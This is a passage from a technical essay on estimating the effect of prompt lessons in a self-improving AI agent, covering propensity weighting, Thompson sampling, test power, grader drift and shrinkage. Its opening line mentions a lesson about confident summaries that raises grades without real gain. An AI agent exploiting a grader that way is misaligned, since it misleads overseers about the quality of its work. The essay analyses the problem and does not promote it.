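Withholding lessons at random doesn't correct errors in the grades. A randomized test of the lesson about confident summaries would fairly accurately measure how much it raises grades, even though the gain is false. Romitelli makes the same point about his own system, whose database stores success as a yes or no without specifying who decides it.

Even if each matching lesson is withheld independently at random, its measured effect still depends on how often the other lessons are present. In the earlier example of two redundant lessons, either one adds 0.20 and the second adds nothing. Withholding each half the time gives each a measured effect of 0.10. Withholding each 10% of the time gives 0.02, because the other lesson is present 90% of the time and already provides the improvement.

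### Weighting by propensity

The coin need not be fair, and its bias can differ between sessions, provided the software records the propensity, which is the probability that it would insert the lesson in that session. For eligible session i, let pᵢ be the propensity, rᵢ the reward, and Zᵢ equal 1 if the software inserted the lesson and 0 if it did not. The inverse-propensity estimate over n eligible sessions is

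effect = (1/n) × Σ [ Zᵢrᵢ/pᵢ − (1 − Zᵢ)rᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ]

Suppose a lesson matches in 100 repair sessions and 100 building sessions. The software inserts it with probability 0.8 in repair sessions and 0.2 in building sessions, and the lesson again adds 0.03 to both.

| | Inserted | Mean | Weight | Withheld | Mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 80 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 20 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Building | 20 | 0.63 | 5 | 80 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

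The plain averages are 0.43 with the lesson and 0.55 without it, a difference of −0.12. The weighted calculation counts each of the 80 repairs with the lesson 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each of the 20 building sessions with the lesson 1/0.2 = 5 times, so that each group represents all 100 sessions of its kind. The weighted averages are (38 + 63)/200 = 0.505 with the lesson and (35 + 60)/200 = 0.475 without it, so the estimated effect of the lesson is +0.03.

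In small samples, dividing by n adds unnecessary noise. If ten sessions all earn 0.5 and fair coin flips put the lesson in only three, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, although every reward is the same. The self-normalized version divides each group's total by the sum of its own weights, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This version has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

### When Thompson sampling supplies the coin

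Thompson sampling chooses lessons randomly, so it can provide the randomness for this estimate without a separate experiment. Bob's code from early March 2026 could not provide this randomness, because the greedy ranking in *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* always produces the same prompt from the same matches and posteriors. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, so the formula would divide by zero.

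The random draws described in *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* and in *Making Decisions*, the documentation of buildlog, a program that selects rules for agents, can provide this random withholding. A lesson's propensity is then the probability that its random number ranks high enough for the lesson to be included in the prompt. The software can estimate this probability by repeating the draw several thousand times. It has to do so during the session or save the posteriors for later, because the next reward will change them.

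Those propensities move towards 0 or 1 as the posteriors narrow. Suppose the formatting and recovery lessons from the first section have each fired 100 times, with average rewards of 0.60 and 0.45, and both match a session with one place left in the prompt. The recovery lesson gets the place with probability 0.016. If it does, that session gets a weight of about 60, and its reward can dominate the estimate. After 400 firings each with the same averages, the probability is below 1 in 100,000.

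*Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* emphasizes that the algorithm never permanently excludes a lesson. But at 2.5 contests a day, the recovery lesson's 1 in 100,000 chance of being inserted means it appears about once in 110 years. The agent almost never withholds the formatting lesson, so it has no sessions without that lesson for comparison. A bandit is supposed to explore less as it learns, because its purpose is to earn reward, but here that keeps the useful recovery lesson ranked below the useless formatting lesson.

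Changing propensities also cause errors if the analyst ignores them. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) warns that changing propensities bias an experiment when outcomes also change over time, and that a bandit that ignores this can earn less reward. Suppose a useless lesson has a propensity of 0.5 in a week when sessions average 0.40, and 0.9 in a week when they average 0.60. With 100 eligible sessions each week, comparing the average outcomes with and without the lesson gives an estimated effect of about +0.10. Using the propensities recorded at the time to weight the sessions gives an estimate of 0.

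### Minimum probabilities of inclusion and exclusion

The usual remedy is to keep every propensity between a minimum such as 0.05 and a maximum such as 0.95, so that no weight exceeds 20. Both limits matter, because the minimum Bob proposed for recovery lessons would keep them in use but wouldn't create any sessions without them.

Some analysts instead leave the bandit unchanged and cap the weights afterwards, for example by treating any propensity below 0.01 as 0.01. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it can't help estimate the effect of a lesson that was never used.

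Bob suggested another rule at the end of March 2026, using a lesson's posterior mean as its probability of insertion. A lesson with a posterior mean of 0.60 would appear in about 60% of its eligible sessions. The weights would stay small, but the agent would keep withholding its best lessons about 40% of the time, long after it had measured them.

Romitelli uses an adaptive rule to choose which sessions take part in a trial, at most 40% of them, and a fair coin to assign the document within the trial. The rule depends on how uncertain the agent is about the session's type of task. Romitelli warns that the estimates would stop being trustworthy if the rule began to respond to the results of a running trial.

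### Memories that never reach the prompt

Randomly withholding lessons only after their keywords match can't measure the effect of a lesson whose keywords never match. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for an agent that answers questions using six memories retrieved by similarity from a store of several hundred.

One way to value a memory is to delete memories from the store at random and compare the answers. But if the agent never retrieves a certain memory, deleting it leaves the prompt unchanged. The measured effect is then zero or close to it, which looks just like evidence that the memory is worthless. Behnam and Wang write the value of storing a memory, for a given question, as a product:

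value in the store = probability of retrieval × effect once retrieved

When the first factor is zero, the product is zero however useful the memory would be in the prompt.

They measured how often this happens on two benchmarks of long conversations, in which annotators had marked the memories needed for each answer. Even with random deletions from the store, the agent never retrieved 54% of the required memories on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo. One question was which streaming service the user had started using most recently. The user had mentioned a free trial of Disney+, but the retriever ranked that memory 23rd of 458. Its estimated effect was exactly 0 over ninety runs with random deletions, with a standard error of 0, but +0.70 over six runs with the memory forced into the prompt, with a standard error of 0.33.

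The Causal Memory Policy method reserves some places in the prompt for memories chosen at random. In the main experiment, it reserved two of the six places and ran each question 90 times, which gave 180 random places for a pool of about 32 memories. Drawing each memory independently would have left about a third of the pool with fewer than five appearances. Balanced assignment, which divides the places evenly and randomizes only their order, gave each memory five or six appearances. LEDGER, the method from the previous section, also brings in rarely used memories, but selects them by how often they have appeared rather than at random.

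Behnam and Wang scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen memory that isn't required. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Deleting memories from the store at random scored 0.54, and assigning places in the prompt at random scored 0.66. The improvement came from memories that the agent seldom or never retrieved by itself. Among memories it retrieved at least 80% of the time, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.655 and 0.658.

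An AUC of 0.66 is modest, and the researchers helped the method by including every required memory in the pool. The practical rules they tried for choosing a pool missed nearly all of the required memories. If the random places had been spread over a full store of 487 memories, each memory would have appeared an average of 0.36 times in 90 runs. Answer quality was lower with the random places, at 0.197 compared with 0.223 on a word-overlap score, but the difference could easily be chance. Most of the loss came from two questions that ordinary retrieval had handled well.

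The agent could not use a memory's value to decide whether to keep it, even when that value was measured well. On LoCoMo, where each conversation has many questions, estimates for a specific question separated required memories from others with an AUC of 0.78. Averaging the estimates over questions lowered the AUC to 0.58, because most required memories mattered for only one question in thirty. The averages also failed to predict which memories would help with new questions. Keeping every memory that had helped with at least one question meant keeping nearly all of them.

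This should affect lessons less, since a lesson gives general advice and its keywords match situations that recur. But the averaging problem would return if an agent inserted random lessons into random sessions to find faulty keywords. A lesson that adds 0.10 in the 5% of sessions where it is relevant, and nothing elsewhere, has an average effect of only 0.005. Checking old transcripts for relevant situations that the keywords missed, as Bob did, finds such lessons with much less effort.

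### Answering the same request with and without a memory

Randomization balances task difficulty only on average. Running the same task with and without the lesson removes differences in difficulty, provided someone can score both results.

*RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses paired answers to decide whether an agent should rely on a stored fact that may be out of date. The user gets one answer immediately, and the agent later produces the alternative in the background. When feedback such as a correction arrives, the software scores both answers against it and takes the difference. This requires an extra model call but doesn't make the user wait. At deployment, the method needs feedback that can also be used to score an answer the user never saw. A corrected address works for this, but a complaint that one report was confusing is little help in scoring an alternative report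 that nobody read.

RegimeCouncil can also work without the second answer, by exploring at a rate of 5%, keeping the propensity between 0.05 and 0.95, and using the inverse-propensity formula. This requires only a reward and a recorded propensity, but each session provides very little information. With a propensity of 0.95 and a reward of 0.5, a session with the memory contributes +0.53 to the estimate and a session without it contributes −10. These contributions average to zero, the correct estimate for a useless memory, but only over many sessions. Across 30 test settings, Kang and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 71.6% with paired answers and 68.9% with single answers.

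Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, runs the model with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The method selects the memory if the model scores higher with it than with no memory, and at least as high as with the altered copy. It had the highest task score (0.846) of the methods compared on 87 questions, and it never selected a planted harmful memory.

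Calculating those scores requires the correct answer, and an agent that has the correct answer doesn't need the memory. The version tested also used the benchmark's labels to filter out harmful memories, so its perfect record of excluding them is weak evidence. Srivastava suggests using a model's predictions instead of the labels in real use, but calculating the scores would still require the correct answers. The procedure is better suited to testing memories on old tasks with known answers than to choosing them during live work.

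A model can also judge the pairs. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to store a memory by inventing three future requests. The memory should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and risk misleading the agent on the third. The system answers each request with and without the memory, and models compare the answers. This needs no real outcomes, but it relies on the requests being realistic and the models judging well. The method matched people's decisions to store or discard in 75.2% of cases, while storing everything would have matched 72.2%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of decision equal weight, was 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything.

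### How many sessions a test takes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and δ is the effect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In the invented agent, σ is 0.25, so a lesson worth 0.05 needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.0625/0.0025 = 392 sessions in each group, or 784 eligible sessions. Its keywords match in 5% of sessions, so the test takes 15,680 sessions, or 314 days. A lesson worth 0.10 needs a quarter as many, which takes 78 days.

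These figures assume that each eligible session has a 50% chance of having the lesson withheld. Withholding it less often loses less of its benefit per session but makes the test longer. If q is the share of sessions in which the lesson is withheld, the test needs 1/(4q(1 − q)) times as many eligible sessions.

| Share withheld | Eligible sessions for an effect of 0.05 | Days | Days for an effect of 0.10 |
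|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 784 | 314 | 78 |
| 10% | 2,178 | 871 | 218 |
| 5% | 4,126 | 1,650 | 413 |

In March 2026, *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?* described a plan to withhold 10% of Bob's matched lessons. Testing a lesson worth 0.05 this way would take over two years at the invented agent's scale.

The agent can test all its lessons over the same period, because each has its own coin. But with fair coins, an average session would lose half of its 7.5 matching lessons. If an average lesson adds 0.01 and the effects add up, the loss is about 0.04 per session for most of a year. Testing a few lessons at a time, beginning with those that match often, reduces this loss. Lessons present in most sessions become the easiest to test with a coin, although the same post calls them impossible to evaluate. A lesson that matches in 60% of the invented agent's sessions reaches 784 eligible sessions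 in 26 days.

Bob's own rule of thumb requires much less data. On 31 March, Bob wrote that a lesson needs at least 30 matched sessions for a reliable signal, or 600 sessions in total at a 5% match rate. If a fair coin split 30 eligible sessions evenly, the estimated effect would have a standard error of 0.091. A lesson with a true effect of 0.05 would reach significance in about 8% of such tests and look harmful in 29%. The effect would have to be about 0.26 for the test to have 80% power. Bob meant the rule for comparing 30 sessions with a lesson against hundreds without it. That comparison lowers the effect needed for 80% power to about 0.13 but brings back the confounding.

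Romitelli found an even lower threshold in his own code. He had set a minimum of 20 samples, but the program never used that setting and required only five outcomes per group. With pass-or-fail outcomes, two groups of five have 36 possible combinations of success counts, and only the two with five successes in one group and none in the other are significant. Romitelli calculates that detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 194 sessions per group, but the standard formula gives 387. His program also closes each trial permanently after one analysis, so it would record most helpful documents as having made no significant difference.

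### Getting more from each session

Adjusting for task type can shorten a randomized test. Random assignment already removes the bias, so the adjustment only has to reduce noise. If half of a lesson's eligible sessions are repairs that average 0.35 and half are building sessions that average 0.60, the gap accounts for a quarter of the variance. Comparing sessions within each type then reduces the number of eligible sessions needed from 784 to 588. The types must be based on information available before the coin flip.

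The agent can test similar lessons as a group. If ten lessons all tell it to check its work, and each matches in different sessions, together they collect 25 eligible sessions a day. The agent could then detect an average effect of 0.05 in 31 days, instead of the 314 it would need for one lesson alone. That average might justify keeping the group or writing more lessons like it, but one of the ten could still be harmful.

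Replaying tasks saves even more runs. Suppose repeated runs of the same task have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the rest of the hypothetical agent's variation comes from differences between tasks. Running each task once with a lesson and once without it cancels those differences, so detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 141 pairs, or 282 runs. A person can also choose tasks where the lesson applies instead of waiting for the keywords to match.

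Bob's replays have been too few or too easy. In *The 3% Problem*, Bob (2026) ran 32 test scenarios once with all lessons and once with none. The agent passed 30 with lessons and 29 without. It passed 28 both ways and failed one both ways. Lessons helped in two of the remaining three and hurt in one. Three coin flips always split at least two to one, so this result is no evidence that the lessons help on average, although Bob treats it as weak evidence that they do. Bob did recognize that one harmful case was too little reason to build software that suppresses lessons on certain tasks, and planned to repeat the test monthly instead.

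*When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* reports that a gain from lessons that Bob had published did not replicate and probably isn't real. It suggests running at least ten trials to tell a real effect of 10% to 15% from noise. More trials don't help, however, if the test measures the wrong skill. *Why Coding Puzzles Can't Test Behavioral Lessons* argues that algorithm puzzles measure an agent's raw capability, whereas lessons about using time well or handling vague requests need tasks where those habits matter. *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* found no overall effect on scenarios that the model could mostly solve without lessons. It adds that a test may check only the final state and miss whether the agent worked properly.

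### Lessons that should stay in the prompt

Some lessons should not be withheld at random in live work. If a lesson tells the agent to back up a database before changing it, withholding it even once could do more harm than the test is worth. The same applies to lessons about permissions, private data and payments. These harms are also usually rare, so even a long test might not detect the benefit of preventing them. Lessons that record a user's explicit instructions should stay in too, because withholding one means disobeying the user. A safer way to measure such lessons is to replay tasks in an isolated copy of the environment.

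Recovery lessons need case-by-case decisions about withholding, because exempting them all would also protect the bad ones. A sensible criterion is the worst likely result of leaving the lesson out. The agent can withhold a merge-conflict lesson if doing so would at worst waste half an hour, but it should never withhold one that stops it from overwriting a colleague's work during the same conflict.

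## Keeping estimates current when things change

A randomized test of a lesson worth 0.05 takes the invented agent 314 days. In that time, its developers will probably replace the model at least once, along with some of the tools and perhaps the grader. These changes can cause drift, which is any change over time in a lesson's effect or in the average reward. Drift makes old rewards misleading, but an agent that discards them may have too few left to tell which lessons work better.

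How much to discard depends on what has drifted. At any given time,

expected reward with a lesson = baseline + the lesson's effect

where the baseline is what the same sessions would earn without the lesson. A rise in the baseline lifts every lesson's rewards and leaves the true order of the lessons unchanged. A change in one lesson's effect can alter that order. Optimizely, a company that sells software for running experiments, calls shifts that affect all options equally symmetric, and other shifts asymmetric.

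| What changes | Baseline | A lesson's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually rises | Disappears if the new model no longer makes the mistake |
| The tools | Can move either way | Turns negative if the lesson describes an old command |
| The mix of tasks | Moves with their difficulty | Changes if the lesson helps more with some tasks |
| The grader | Can jump overnight | Looks larger or smaller, even if the true effect is the same |
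| The lesson's own text | Barely moves | Changes for that lesson |
| The rest of the library | Moves a little | Changes if the lessons overlap or depend on each other |

Changing an agent's model can reverse which of two kinds of advice works better. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, an agent worked through 1,200 hard reasoning problems with either past episodes or general guidance in its prompt. Episodes did better by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.2, while guidance did better by 4.7 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers ran each combination only once, but with 1,200 problems, chance probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

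The bandit causes some of the drift in the last row. When it shows one of two redundant lessons more often, the other lesson's effect falls, even though nothing outside the library has changed.

### When every score rises

Suppose a new grader lifts the invented agent's average reward from 0.45 to 0.55 overnight. Two lessons have no effect at all. The older one had been firing for 60 days before the switch, and the newer one joined the library on the day of the switch. After another 30 days, the log would look like this:

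| | Firings at 0.45 | Firings at 0.55 | Average reward | Lift over the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older lesson | 150 | 75 | 0.483 | 0 |
| Newer lesson | 0 | 75 | 0.550 | +0.068 |

If both lessons compete for one place in the prompt, Thompson sampling will now choose the newer one about 84% of the time. The gap in average reward shrinks slowly, as new sessions dilute the old ones. After 60 days it is still 0.05, which is as large as the effect of a useful lesson, and after a year it is 0.014.

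Bob's average reward rose by far more than this between March and April 2026. In mid-April Bob also moved its grading from Anthropic to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Bob reports that the rewards shifted noticeably and warns against comparing lifts across the switch. But for the April analysis, Bob describes controlling only for the category of work. That analysis covers 2,058 sessions, which take at least six weeks at one every half hour, so the log must include sessions from both before and after the switch. Some of the 31 lessons that looked significantly helpful may have looked that way only because they fired more often under the more generous grader.

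### Comparing within periods

The remedy is to stratify the log by period instead of by task type, starting a new period whenever the baseline may have changed. In the example above, both lessons have zero lift before and after the switch, wherever a comparison is possible.

Optimizely gives an example with two versions of a web page. The old version converts 10% of visitors in November and 20% in December, while the new version converts 20% and 30%, so it is 10 points better in both months. Suppose the page gets 1,000 visitors a month, and the software splits them evenly in November but sends 75% to the old version in December. The overall rates are 16% for the old version and about 23% for the new one. The difference is only 7 points because the old version received more of the visitors in December, when both versions converted better. Averaging the two monthly differences gives the correct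 difference of 10 points.

Optimizely's software starts a new period whenever the split of visitors changes. Seasonal change can't bias the comparison within a period, because the split is constant. The software knows the split exactly but would have to estimate the seasonal change. Thompson sampling changes the split after every session, but an agent can create usable periods by updating its posteriors only once a week.

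The periods also need weights. Optimizely weights each one by its number of visitors. Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Three Worlds*, derive weights that give a more precise estimate if the true difference is constant:

weight of a period ∝ 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sessions with and without the lesson. Suppose a lesson fires in 5 of 500 sessions in one period and 75 of 500 in the next. Weighting the periods equally would give the estimated lift a standard error of 0.058, because the period with 5 firings would count as much as the one with 75. The formula weights the periods 7% and 93%, which reduces the standard error to 0.030.

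Within-period comparison removes only the shifts that all lessons share. If a new grader raises J, the multiplier on true differences, from 0.60 to 0.80, a true effect of 0.05 appears as 0.03 before the switch and 0.04 after it. That does little harm to a ranking, but a fault that affects only one arm is more serious. Bob (2026), in *When the grader can't read your tool format*, found that the grading had misclassified 97% of sessions run with Codex, one of the agent programs Bob uses, as low-quality work. The bandit had almost stopped choosing Codex. Comparing within periods would not have corrected those scores, because Codex's sessions looked worse than the others' in every period with the fault.

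### How a bandit amplifies the shift

A moving baseline distorts estimates most when the bandit is also changing how often each lesson appears. Suppose lesson B is better than lesson A by 0.02 in each of two weeks, and the baseline rises by 0.10 from the first week to the second.

| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 firings, mean 0.43 | 80 firings, mean 0.45 |
| Week 2 | 80 firings, mean 0.53 | 20 firings, mean 0.55 |
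| Both weeks | 100 firings, mean 0.51 | 100 firings, mean 0.47 |

B has a higher average reward than A in each week but a lower one overall, because most of A's firings came in the better week. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A bandit that ranks lessons by their overall averages will show A even more often. If the baseline keeps rising, A will receive most of the high rewards and its lead will look increasingly well supported.

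*Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference* (Fiez, Gamez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this "vicious cycle" with a case study from Amazon. A marketer has been running message A on a retail page and uses Thompson sampling to test message B against it. After day 8 the algorithm shows A to most visitors. On day 14 a significance test finds no difference, partly because so few visitors have seen B. The marketer then sees in the daily figures that B did better on most days.

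The 2024 paper reports live tests that split traffic evenly between Thompson sampling and a second method. The second method shows every remaining message equally often and drops one only when the data show that it isn't the best. In one test, it dropped Arm 1 as the worst message after two weeks, but by the end of the test Thompson sampling was sending nearly all its traffic to Arm 1.

Fiez and colleagues traced the cause day by day. Between days 22 and 25, every message performed worse than before. Thompson sampling was showing Arm 1 to almost nobody, so the other arms' posterior means fell while Arm 1's stayed where it was. Arm 1 then looked relatively good and began to receive traffic just as all the messages recovered, which raised its mean.

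The researchers ran dozens of these tests and reported only some that were particularly interesting, so the failure rate is unknown. In another test, where the baseline moved only mildly, Thompson sampling earned 2.45% more than the alternative. The gaps between marketing messages were fairly stable even when the daily averages moved a lot. The gaps between lessons are probably less stable, since a new model may no longer make the mistake that a lesson was written to prevent.

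A library has the same problem whenever lessons compete for space in the prompt. The reverse of Arm 1's case is harder to notice. If a lesson drops out of the prompt and the baseline then rises, the lesson's score stays at the old, lower level because few new sessions include it. Weighting each reward by its recorded propensity corrects the comparison, as long as the lesson still appears occasionally.

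### Discounting and sliding windows

Comparing within periods doesn't help when a lesson's own effect changes, so the estimate has to give recent sessions more weight. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that ordinary bandit algorithms handle such changes poorly. If an algorithm's regret over T sessions grows only with the logarithm of T when nothing changes, its regret must be at least of order T/log T when arms change abruptly, which is almost as bad as losing a fixed amount in every session.

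Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, adapt Thompson sampling by shrinking old evidence a little at every step. For a library, each lesson has a success total S and a failure total F, which both start at 0. After each session with reward r, the algorithm

1. multiplies S and F by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every lesson in the library
2. adds r to S and 1 − r to F for each lesson that fired
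3. uses Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) as each lesson's posterior in the next session.

When a lesson doesn't fire, S and F shrink in proportion, so their ratio stays the same while the posterior widens. The estimate becomes less certain, which makes the algorithm more likely to try the lesson again. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) does the same with normal distributions, and caps the variance because uncertainty about rewards between 0 and 1 is limited.

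The amount of evidence that survives is easy to calculate. A reward from j sessions ago has a weight of γʲ. If a lesson fires in a share p of sessions, its total weight settles on average at

p × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = p / (1 − γ)

In the invented agent, p is 0.05, so with γ = 0.99 each lesson keeps the equivalent of five observations, however long the agent runs. The lesson's posterior is about Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a standard deviation of 0.18. Old evidence loses half its weight in 69 sessions (ln 2 / −ln 0.99), or 1.4 days.

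| γ | Observations kept | Posterior standard deviation | Standard error of the weighted average | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.079 | 1.4 days |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 14 days |
| 0.9995 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 28 days |
| 0.9999 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 139 days |

The fourth column uses the agent's actual reward noise of 0.25, which the Beta posterior overstates. Even so, at γ = 0.99 the error is larger than a useful lesson's effect of 0.05. If two lessons' average rewards differ by 0.05, the better one will win only about 55% of the random draws. At γ = 0.999 the error is half the effect, but two weeks after a change, half of the evidence still comes from before it.

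bayesianbandits' *Choosing and Tuning a Decay Rate*, the guide to a Python library for bandit algorithms, gives 1/(1 − γ) as the approximate number of observations that a model remembers, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. For a lesson that fires in 5% of sessions, those 100 are sessions, and the lesson fires in only five of them. The guide also recommends discounting on a fixed schedule instead of with every update, because tastes and tools don't change faster when more data arrive. If the invented agent multiplied its totals by 0.95 every night, each lesson would keep about 50 observations. Doubling the number of sessions per day would double the evidence without making the agent forget any faster.

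A sliding window drops old rewards entirely instead of gradually discounting them. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) describes an algorithm that builds each posterior from only the last τ rounds. A window of 1,000 sessions would give each of the invented agent's lessons about 50 firings to estimate from, as with γ = 0.999, but 1,000 sessions after a change, the window would contain none of the old rewards.

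Fiandri and colleagues express the choice of window as a sum. Up to a constant factor, the number of times the algorithm plays an inferior arm in T rounds is at most

(rounds in which the window is misleading) + T ln(τ) / (Δ²τ)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and the others in the remaining rounds. A longer window adds misleading rounds after each change but reduces the noise term. With a gap of 0.05, the noise term is larger than T unless the window is longer than about 3,200 sessions, or 65 days. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that changes every month, though it describes the trade-off correctly.

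### The arm with 261 selections

*The bandit that forgot every reward* (Bob, 2026) gives an example of this arithmetic from a bandit that picks the agent program and model for each session. The arm for GPT-5.4 on gptme had 261 selections and 116 recorded wins, but its posterior was Beta(1.26, 1.15), which is only 0.41 observations after subtracting the prior. The arm for the same model on Codex had 265 selections and a posterior of Beta(10.85, 9.32), or 18.2 observations.

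The bandit had made 4,290 updates, and each one multiplied the evidence for every arm by 0.99. The gptme arm received 6.1% of the selections, or one in every 16 updates on average. Sixteen updates remove only 15% of the evidence (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), so Bob was wrong to conclude that a gap of that length erased what the arm had gained from its last selection. If the selections had been evenly spread, the arm would have kept about 6 observations (0.061/0.01), 15 times as many as it had.

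The formula predicts about 6 observations for the Codex arm too, but that arm had three times as many. Both differences probably arose because the bandit had chosen Codex often in recent rounds and gptme hardly at all. An arm that is never selected takes about 268 rounds to fall from 6.1 observations to 0.41, or between five and six days at Bob's usual pace.

The discounting doesn't explain such a long absence. A draw from Beta(1.26, 1.15) exceeds 0.7 about 31% of the time, so ordinary Thompson sampling would soon have tried the arm again. Something else probably kept it out, such as a usage quota or a change in the list of available arms.

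Bob's fix was to discount an arm only when the bandit selects it. The argument was that an unselected arm produces no new results, so there is no reason to reduce its evidence. Most of the literature on changing bandits supports discounting unselected arms too. Garivier and Moulines point out that an arm can change while nobody is playing it. This applies to gptme, since its developers update it whether or not Bob runs it. Discounting an unselected arm widens its posterior to allow for unobserved changes, without recording a failure.

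Raj and Kalyani describe how discounting only the selected arm can fail when a poor arm improves and overtakes the best arm, whose own performance hasn't changed. The poor arm's posterior stays narrow and low while it isn't being played, so the algorithm rarely selects it and can miss the improvement. Under Bob's new rule, an arm with 261 selections keeps about 93 observations, even if all of them are months old. Bob's bandit is also forced to try neglected arms, which reduces this risk. His test of the fix checks that at least twice as much evidence survives, but not that the bandit adapts when an arm's performance changes.

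A slower discount would have been a better remedy. With γ = 0.999 applied to every arm, an arm selected at even intervals 6.1% of the time would keep the equivalent of about 60 observations, and its posterior would still widen if it went unselected for a long time.

Bob left the lesson bandit unchanged, reasoning that every lesson has a chance to fire in every session. If it also uses a decay factor of 0.99, a lesson that fires in 5% of sessions keeps about five observations, fewer than the six that an evenly selected gptme arm would have kept.

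### Detecting changes and resetting

Constant forgetting wastes good data while nothing is changing. The alternative is to keep all the data until evidence of a change appears, then start again. CUSUM-UCB, one of the algorithms that Fiandri and colleagues survey, adds up deviations from an arm's usual reward and resets when the sum gets too large. In theory the two approaches do about equally well, since both have regret bounds of order √(ΥT), apart from logarithmic factors, where Υ is the number of changes.

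In a library, change detection works well for the baseline but poorly for single lessons. The power formula for randomized tests also applies to comparing sessions before and after a date. The invented agent needs 98 sessions on each side, which takes two days, to detect a rise of 0.10 in the average reward. It needs 392 firings on each side, or 157 days, to detect that a lesson's effect has fallen from 0.05 to 0. Because detecting such a change takes so many firings, a lift that changes sign from month to month, as the one for Bob's lesson on persistence did, is usually weak evidence that the lesson's effect has changed.

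Using dates that the developers already know is therefore more practical. The agent's software can record the versions of the model, the grader and each lesson with every session. Bob already ignores transcripts from before a lesson's latest edit when checking its keywords, and the same rule would make sense for its score. A substantial rewrite produces a new lesson, which should start again at Beta(1, 1), but fixing a typo needn't affect the score.

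A new model affects every lesson in the library, and after a full reset each lesson would need 40 days to collect another 100 firings. A partial reset loses less evidence. Multiplying S and F by 0.25 reduces 100 observations to 25 and raises the posterior's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.09, with almost no change in the mean. New evidence then outweighs the old after 25 firings, or ten days. The factor of 0.25 is a guess about how much of the old evidence still applies, as is the choice to keep all of it or none of it.

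Resets stop working if the agent edits its lessons constantly. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, a model rewrites each piece of guidance after every task that used it, so a given wording rarely has more than one reward. The controller avoids this problem by learning about four broad actions, such as inserting guidance or inserting nothing. It multiplies the evidence for all four by 0.98 after every task, so an observation loses half its weight in 34 tasks. An action taken a quarter of the time keeps the equivalent of about 12 observations, from which the controller has to estimate up to nine coefficients. The discount also weakens the initial regularization that stabilizes the estimates when data are scarce. The bayesianbandits documentation describes this side effect, and the library offers a version that restores the lost regularization after each step.

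The researchers tested whether the controller needs to keep learning by freezing it halfway through each of four benchmarks. First-attempt success fell by between 0.6 and 5.5 points. The largest drop came on a benchmark with only 273 tasks and one run per condition, where chance could produce a difference of that size. The experiment compared continued learning only with freezing, so it doesn't show whether a controller that kept learning without forgetting old results would have done just as well.

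## Deciding which lessons to keep

Even up-to-date estimates contain noise, so an agent that promotes the lessons with the highest estimates will tend to promote the luckiest ones. Suppose all 150 lessons in the invented library are useless and nothing confounds the comparison. After ten days each lesson has fired about 25 times, so its measured effect has a standard error of 0.25/√25 = 0.05. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The lesson with the highest estimate will appear to help by about 2.65 × 0.05 = 0.13, and the one with the lowest will appear to do as much harm.

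Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Each of the 150 estimates is right on average, and the error comes only from picking the highest. More data reduces the error, so after 40 days the best useless lesson would appear to be worth +0.07. Having fewer lessons helps less, since even the best of 15 useless lessons would appear to be worth +0.09 after ten days.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

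Now suppose the lessons' true effects do differ, with an average of zero and a standard deviation τ of 0.03. A lesson that measures +0.20 could be extraordinarily good, or it could be a modest lesson with a lucky record. If x is the measured effect and σ its standard error, the most probable true effect δ is the one that minimizes

δ²/τ² + (x − δ)²/σ²

The first term grows as the lesson becomes more exceptional, and the second grows as the measurement error becomes larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives

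δ = x × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.0009/0.0034, or 0.26, so the measured +0.20 shrinks to about +0.05. The standard deviation around that estimate is 0.026, so the lesson almost certainly helps.

In this library, the lesson with the highest estimate would have an average estimated value of +0.15 and an average true value of +0.04. The truly best lesson would be worth about +0.08, but it usually wouldn't rank first.

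Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of lessons if every estimate is equally precise, but otherwise it can reverse the order. For example, an estimate of +0.15 from 10 firings shrinks to +0.02, while an estimate of +0.06 from 100 firings shrinks to +0.04.

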